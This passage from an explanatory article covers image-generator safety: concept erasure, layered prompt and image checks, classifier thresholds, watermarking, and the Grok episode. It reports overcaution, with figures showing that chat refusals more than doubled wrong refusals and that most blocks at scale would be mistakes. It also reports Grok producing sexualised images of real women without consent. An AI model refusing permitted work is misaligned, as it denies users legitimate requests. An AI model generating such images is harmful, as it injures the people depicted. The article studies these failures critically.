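Google researchers measured this damage in Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*. They erased 10 objects and 15 artists, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five methods. They then asked each edited model for the erased concept and for similar ones that should have survived, such as a tiger after erasing "cat". CLIP judged whether each picture showed what the prompt asked for:

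| Method | Erased object | Similar objects | Erased artist | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 86.5% | 85.0% | 72.3% | 69.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 15.1% | 40.3% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 21.1% | 61.0% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 20.2% | 49.2% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 8.7% | 22.8% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 14.5% | 27.4% |

A perfect method would bring the first and third columns close to zero and leave the others unchanged. UCE did the least damage, but the model still drew the erased object 41.8% of the time. Receler erased the most, but it cut the share of recognisable pictures in the style of similar artists by two-thirds. CLIP sometimes misidentifies styles and objects, but these errors are unlikely to explain differences this large.

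Erasure can also be too narrow. After ESD erased an object, prompts with related wordings, such as "kitten" in place of "cat", still produced recognisable pictures 50.5% of the time, down from 90.2%.

The choice of replacement may affect these results. Amara and colleagues used an empty text as the replacement wherever a method needed one. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that erasing "English springer", a breed of dog, with an empty replacement sharply reduced the model's ability to draw closely related concepts. Unrelated concepts were unaffected, except for the oboe and the bell cote (a small structure that holds church bells), which the original model had drawn correctly only about 60% of the time. So erasure may also damage unrelated concepts that the model had learned poorly.

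Upman (2026) notes in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* that methods that steer the model during generation can also be too coarse to separate a concept from others that look like it. A developer who erases a living artist's style may therefore weaken the styles of several other artists who did not request removal.

It is also hard to tell whether a concept is gone. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish between making a concept less likely and interfering with the process that guides the model towards it. In the second case, much of what the model learned about the concept may remain. They also found a trade-off between limiting side effects and resisting prompts designed to bring the concept back. Researchers have often recovered concepts that seemed erased, although Gandikota and colleagues had claimed that users couldn't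 get around ESD even with the weights.

### Why this matters most for open-weight models

On a hosted service such as OpenAI's, checks on requests and generated images may catch what the data filter missed, and the provider can replace the model for every user at once.

The developer of an open-weight model can't enforce any later check. The first Stable Diffusion came with a filter for unsafe images, but users had the code and could easily switch it off. The only protection that necessarily comes with every copy is what the model learned or failed to learn. That protection is less secure than it would be on a hosted service, because users can also change the weights.

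Developers can't recall an open-weight model either. By the time Stanford published its findings, Stability AI had released more strictly filtered versions, but an early version of Stable Diffusion was still the most popular model for generating explicit images. "We can't take that back," said Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, because many people already had it on their computers. Cleaning LAION-5B didn't change models already trained on the old version.

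Thiel called for websites to stop distributing such models. In August 2024, the company Runway removed an early version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face, a major site for sharing models, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The removal made the model harder to find but did not affect existing copies.

Google trained Imagen partly on LAION data. In 2022, after an audit found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in the dataset, Google decided not to release the model to the public.

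## Checking requests and finished images in a deployed system

Filtering and concept erasure still leave the model able to produce some unwanted images. The provider of a hosted model can also check each request and each finished image, and block any that break its policy. These checks are much easier to correct than the model. If a check wrongly blocks photographs of breastfeeding, the provider can change it without retraining the model.

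A check can also be narrower than erasure. In March 2025, OpenAI added a refusal for requests for images in the style of a living artist. The refusal blocks the request without changing the model's weights, so it doesn't make the model worse at producing the styles of similar artists.

### One request through the layers

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks ChatGPT for a realistic picture of that person being arrested. According to OpenAI's system cards, several things can stop the picture:

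1. The chat model reads the request and can decline to call the image generator.
2. A separate check compares the request with OpenAI's policy before generation starts.
3. A monitor, which is a model trained to reason about the policy, examines the text and the uploaded photograph.
4. The generator makes the picture. It may produce something harmless instead, such as the colleague standing beside a parked police car.
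5. The monitor examines the finished picture before the user sees it.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI added a step that analyses uploaded pictures and prompts together. For example, a user might upload a photograph of a colleague and write "show this person being arrested". The photograph is harmless by itself, and the prompt could be a request for a film poster, so the monitor can detect the possible harm only by considering both.

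The final check, on the finished image, is necessary because even an innocent request can produce an unwanted picture. The earlier checks save the computation needed to generate pictures that the user will never see.

OpenAI also checks uploaded pictures for child abuse images. It uses a tool from the child-safety organisation Thorn to compare the pictures with fingerprints of known material. It rejects confirmed matches, reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, and bans the account. It also uses a classifier to detect new abuse images.

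Image models can now write long, legible text, so the images they produce can include detailed instructions. When OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with prompts for infographics about dangerous substances, a bioweapons expert judged that a few were accurate enough to potentially help a novice. OpenAI therefore uses a monitor to check every input and output against a separate policy on biological risks. It tested the monitor on 772 images of this kind, but reported only that recall and precision were comparable to those of its checks on text.

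### Where to set the threshold

A safety classifier usually gives a score, and the provider sets the score at which the system blocks a request or image. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free model that returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm, along with an overall flag. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which introduces an image classifier built on Google's Gemma 3, criticises some earlier classifiers for only labelling content safe or unsafe, because different applications can tolerate different levels of risk.

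Two measures describe the trade-off:

recall = violating items caught / all violating items

precision = violating items caught / all items flagged

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more violating items, but it usually flags more harmless ones too. In 2025, OpenAI used a classifier to detect realistic pictures of children among uploads, which at launch users were not allowed to edit. OpenAI tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, so edits to pictures of some young-looking adults would also be blocked.

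On a test set of almost 4,000 images, 1,113 of them realistic pictures of children, the classifier had a recall of 97% and a precision of 80%. It therefore found about 1,080 of the pictures of children and wrongly flagged about 270 (roughly 9%) of the other 2,900 or so images.

Precision would be lower on a service where fewer uploads show children. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 uploads show a child and the other rates stay the same. The classifier would flag about 48 of those 50 and about 89 of the other 950, so only about a third of the flagged pictures would show a child.

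### What two checks catch together

The Images 2.0 card from April 2026 has the most detailed results. OpenAI let the model generate one picture for each of 3,112 prompts designed to produce violating images. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and by consensus 685 (22.0%) violated the policy. OpenAI then determined which of the 685 each check would have caught.

The image check caught 598 of them (87.3%), and the prompt check caught 529 (77.2%). The prompt check caught 60 that the image check had missed, which is enough to work out the rest:

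| | Prompt check caught it | Prompt check missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image check caught it | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Image check missed it | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

Together the two checks caught 658 violating images, a recall of 96.1%. The other 27, or 0.9% of all the images in the test, would have reached the user.

If the two checks made their mistakes independently, the share that both missed would be

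0.127 × 0.228 = 0.029

or 2.9%, about 20 images. The actual number was 27. The prompt check caught 78% of the pictures that the image check also caught, but only 69% of those that the image check missed, so some cases seem to be difficult for both. The evidence for this is modest, because independent checks would produce a link at least this strong about 5% of the time by chance.

The request check and the image check will probably miss some of the same cases, because both apply the same policy and a borderline case may look acceptable in both the words and the picture. A provider that adds a third check therefore can't predict how many images will get through by multiplying the three miss rates.

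### A generator that changes the request

Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, in which the model reasons about a request before generating an image. OpenAI trained it to turn a request that violates policy into a safe one where possible. Thinking mode produced so few violating images that OpenAI had to run the prompts again to collect enough for a reliable measurement.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
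|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violating images missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Judged by recall, thinking mode looks much worse. But recall describes only the violating images, and there were far fewer of them. The share of adversarial prompts that end with an unsafe picture is

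share of images that violate the policy × (1 − recall)

This gives 0.220 × 0.039 in instant mode and 0.067 × 0.125 in thinking mode, almost the same result.

Recall probably fell because the thinking model had already dealt with the obvious cases. If a request is plainly for gore, the model can recognise it and draw something milder. The remaining violating images would then come mostly from requests whose problem is harder to see, and these are also harder for the checks to catch. In thinking mode, both checks missed together 12.5% of the time, close to the 12.0% expected if their misses were independent.

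Other companies also differ in how much they rely on the generator itself. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* compared Google's Nano Banana Pro with ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on a benchmark called T2ISafety. Nano Banana Pro, which tends to change prompts to produce safer images, had a safe rate of 52%. Seedream 4.5, which tends either to block a request or to let it through unchanged, had a safe rate of 40%, and its images can be very disturbing when its filters fail. These rates can't be compared directly with the 99% for OpenAI's system, which was measured with different prompts and a different judge.

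### Images 2.5 and the problem of comparing cards

The Images 2.5 card covers two models, Sunburst and Flare, and sorts the results of adversarial prompts by whether the user gets a safe image, gets no image because a check blocked the request or the picture, or sees an unsafe image. OpenAI reports unsafe images for 1.09% of prompts with Sunburst and 1.41% with Flare, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0 on the same prompts.

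Neither improvement is statistically significant. However, the share of prompts that led to a safe image rose measurably, from 75.2% to 77.0% with Sunburst and 79.4% with Flare, so the checks had less to block.

The results by category show that the checks matter much more for some kinds of content than for others. These are Sunburst's:

| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
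| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

The checks stopped about nine in ten prompts for sexual content but only one in ten for wrongdoing, even though wrongdoing had the highest share of unsafe images. The boundary may be harder to judge for wrongdoing, since the same diagram of a lock could be used for a school exercise or a burglary.

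Some categories had few prompts. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, in which 0.52% is one image and the 2.07% recorded for Images 2.0 is four. The percentages for extremism are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts. Sunburst showed no unsafe images in that category, but with so few prompts its true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

The unsafe-image rates in the two cards, 0.9% for Images 2.0 and 1.09% for Images 2.5, can't be reliably compared. Images 2.0 scored 1.64% in the later card, so something other than the model must have changed, possibly the prompts, the safeguards or the grading. The counting methods also differ. For the first card, the model generated every image and the test measured what the checks would have caught, while the second card's results include prompts that a check stopped. Comparisons within one card are more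 reliable, but they still depend on automated labels that OpenAI says may contain errors.

OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a system card for Images 2.6, which covers safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance. Its results can be compared with these only if the prompts, safeguards and grading match.

### Harmless requests that get blocked

The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't give the rate at which the checks block requests that the policy allows. Judging the checks also requires this rate, because a system that refused everything would never show an unsafe image.

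The card for GPT-4o's image generator, from March 2025, did. OpenAI measured both kinds of error on three sets of prompts, with only the prompt and output checks in place and then with the chat model able to refuse as well:

| Prompts | Unsafe output, checks only | Unsafe output, with chat refusals | Wrongly refused, checks only | Wrongly refused, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From human testers trying to defeat the system | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
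| From an automated version of that test | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Based on realistic use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the human testers' prompts, chat refusals removed about a third of the unsafe outputs but more than doubled the wrong refusals. On realistic prompts, they had little effect on either. Even these prompts came from the safety categories, so an ordinary request for cups and a teapot should fail less than 0.4% of the time.

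Wrong refusals are easiest to notice near the edge of a policy. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complains that the API blocked a picture of two women in goth make-up and leotards presenting an aerobics programme. The error message said that the output check had classified the picture as sexual. According to the post's title, ChatGPT always produced it, so two products from one company can apply the same policy differently, though one complaint can't show how common this is.

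Better classifiers can reduce false alarms without missing more harmful images. In November 2026, OpenAI released a new classifier for child abuse images and offered it free to vetted organisations. In an evaluation on uploaded images, OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool and find about as much abuse, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Each flag would therefore be about twice as likely to be correct. Reviewers at fal, an early tester, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images.

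Outsiders rarely get such figures. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write that platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers to find new abuse images. The companies that made those classifiers were reluctant to publish evidence of how well they work, according to the paper. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the published evaluation lets other organisations use the classifier more effectively and improve on it.

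### What small rates mean at 4 billion images a week

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of its users try to make forbidden images. Assume, purely for illustration, that one in 10,000 of the 4 billion images a week that OpenAI reports starts as an adversarial request, and that these requests resemble the Images 2.5 test. Then

4,000,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.0109 ≈ 4,400

unsafe images would get through each week. If the checks also blocked 0.5% of harmless requests, they would stop about 20 million of them.

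On the same assumptions, the checks would correctly block about 88,000 adversarial requests a week, so more than 99% of blocks would be mistakes. The false-alarm rate would have to fall below about one in 45,000 for correct blocks to outnumber mistakes. Measuring a rate that low requires hundreds of thousands of ordinary requests and someone to judge the blocked ones, but the published tests used a few thousand adversarial prompts.

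If each attempt had a 1.09% chance of producing an unsafe image, someone who made 50 independent attempts would have a 42% chance of getting at least one. A check that judges each request separately can't prevent this, so providers also look for patterns over time. OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to find continuing biological misuse, and suspends some of the accounts involved. According to Newsroom America, ChatGPT shows people looking for child abuse images a warning that points them towards help, deletes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours.

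### Grok and pictures of real people

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X replied to photographs of women and asked Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into X, to show the women in bikinis or transparent clothing. xAI's checks often allowed these harmful requests, and Grok posted the resulting images publicly, where the women and their followers could see them.

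The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so it could be off by about 20% in either direction by chance alone. The group counted swimwear as sexualised and did not have the prompts, so its figures can't show how many images were made by altering a real person's photograph without consent. The New York Times more cautiously estimated that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, about 41% of its public images in that time.

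Even the lower share is far too high to be the result of rare classifier mistakes. On January 9, xAI limited image generation through Grok's replies on X to paying subscribers, so fewer people could make such pictures, but subscribers still could. On January 14, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers.

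Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, and told it that the people shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and for 29 of 43 (67%) later that month, a fall that could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or very similar prompts, so blocking them was technically possible.

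Within weeks, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X on January 12 under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. California's attorney general started an investigation two days later and soon ordered xAI to stop. On January 26, the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue.

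### Laws on intimate images

The laws differ in whether they apply to the person who makes a picture, the person who shares it, the platform or the company behind the tool.

The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Someone who makes such an image but keeps it private doesn't violate the Act. The Act also defines intimate images by nudity or sexual conduct, which leaves out many of Grok's bikini pictures. In January 2026, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let victims sue people who make or share sexual forgeries.

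The law in England and Wales goes further. Sharing an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent has been an offence since January 2024, and creating one or asking someone else to create it became an offence on February 6, 2026. The definition is broader than the American one because it includes pictures of people in their underwear. Indecent images of children, including realistic computer-made ones, were already illegal. The government also used its Crime and Policing Bill to target companies that supply tools designed to undress people in pictures.

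A 2024 European Union directive gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to share manipulated sexual images without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm. After the Grok episode, EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to add a ban to the AI Act on systems made to produce child abuse images or sexual images of identifiable people without consent. The ban also covers systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such images. Companies would have until December 2, 2026 to comply.

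American and British laws against sharing such images cannot undo the harm once an image has spread, and the victim may not know who made it. A duty on the provider applies before the image spreads, but someone who runs an open-weight model at home does not go through a provider.

### Marking images as AI-generated

After an image passes the checks, a provider can mark it to help people find out where it came from. OpenAI uses two kinds of mark.

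C2PA is an industry standard for metadata, information stored in the image file alongside the picture. The program that makes the image writes a record of how it was made, including a checksum of the picture, and signs the record with a secret key. Other software can detect changes to the record by verifying the signature, and changes to the picture by recomputing the checksum. The record can hold precise information, such as the name of the tool, but it is lost when a website saves a new copy of the picture without its metadata.

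A watermark is part of the picture itself. SynthID, developed by Google DeepMind, makes small changes to the pixels that people can't see but a trained detector can recognise. The pattern is designed to survive ordinary processing such as compression, though it carries less information than a signed record. Images 2.0 had an invisible watermark that OpenAI could look for with internal tools. With Images 2.5, OpenAI adopted SynthID for pictures made through ChatGPT, Codex and its programming interface, and kept the C2PA metadata. Neither card reports how often the watermarks survive or how often a detector finds one in a picture that has none.

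A valid mark is good evidence that a picture came from a particular company's system, but a missing mark is little help in identifying the source, because the picture may be a photograph, a copy that has lost its metadata, or the output of a model that adds no marks. The EU's AI Act requires providers to add machine-detectable marks to generated images, which should make unmarked images from the large services less common.

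The marks help newspapers check suspicious photographs and platforms decide which images to label. They don't prevent anyone from making or sharing an image, and labeling a fake nude as AI-generated does little to help the woman it depicts if her colleagues are passing it around.
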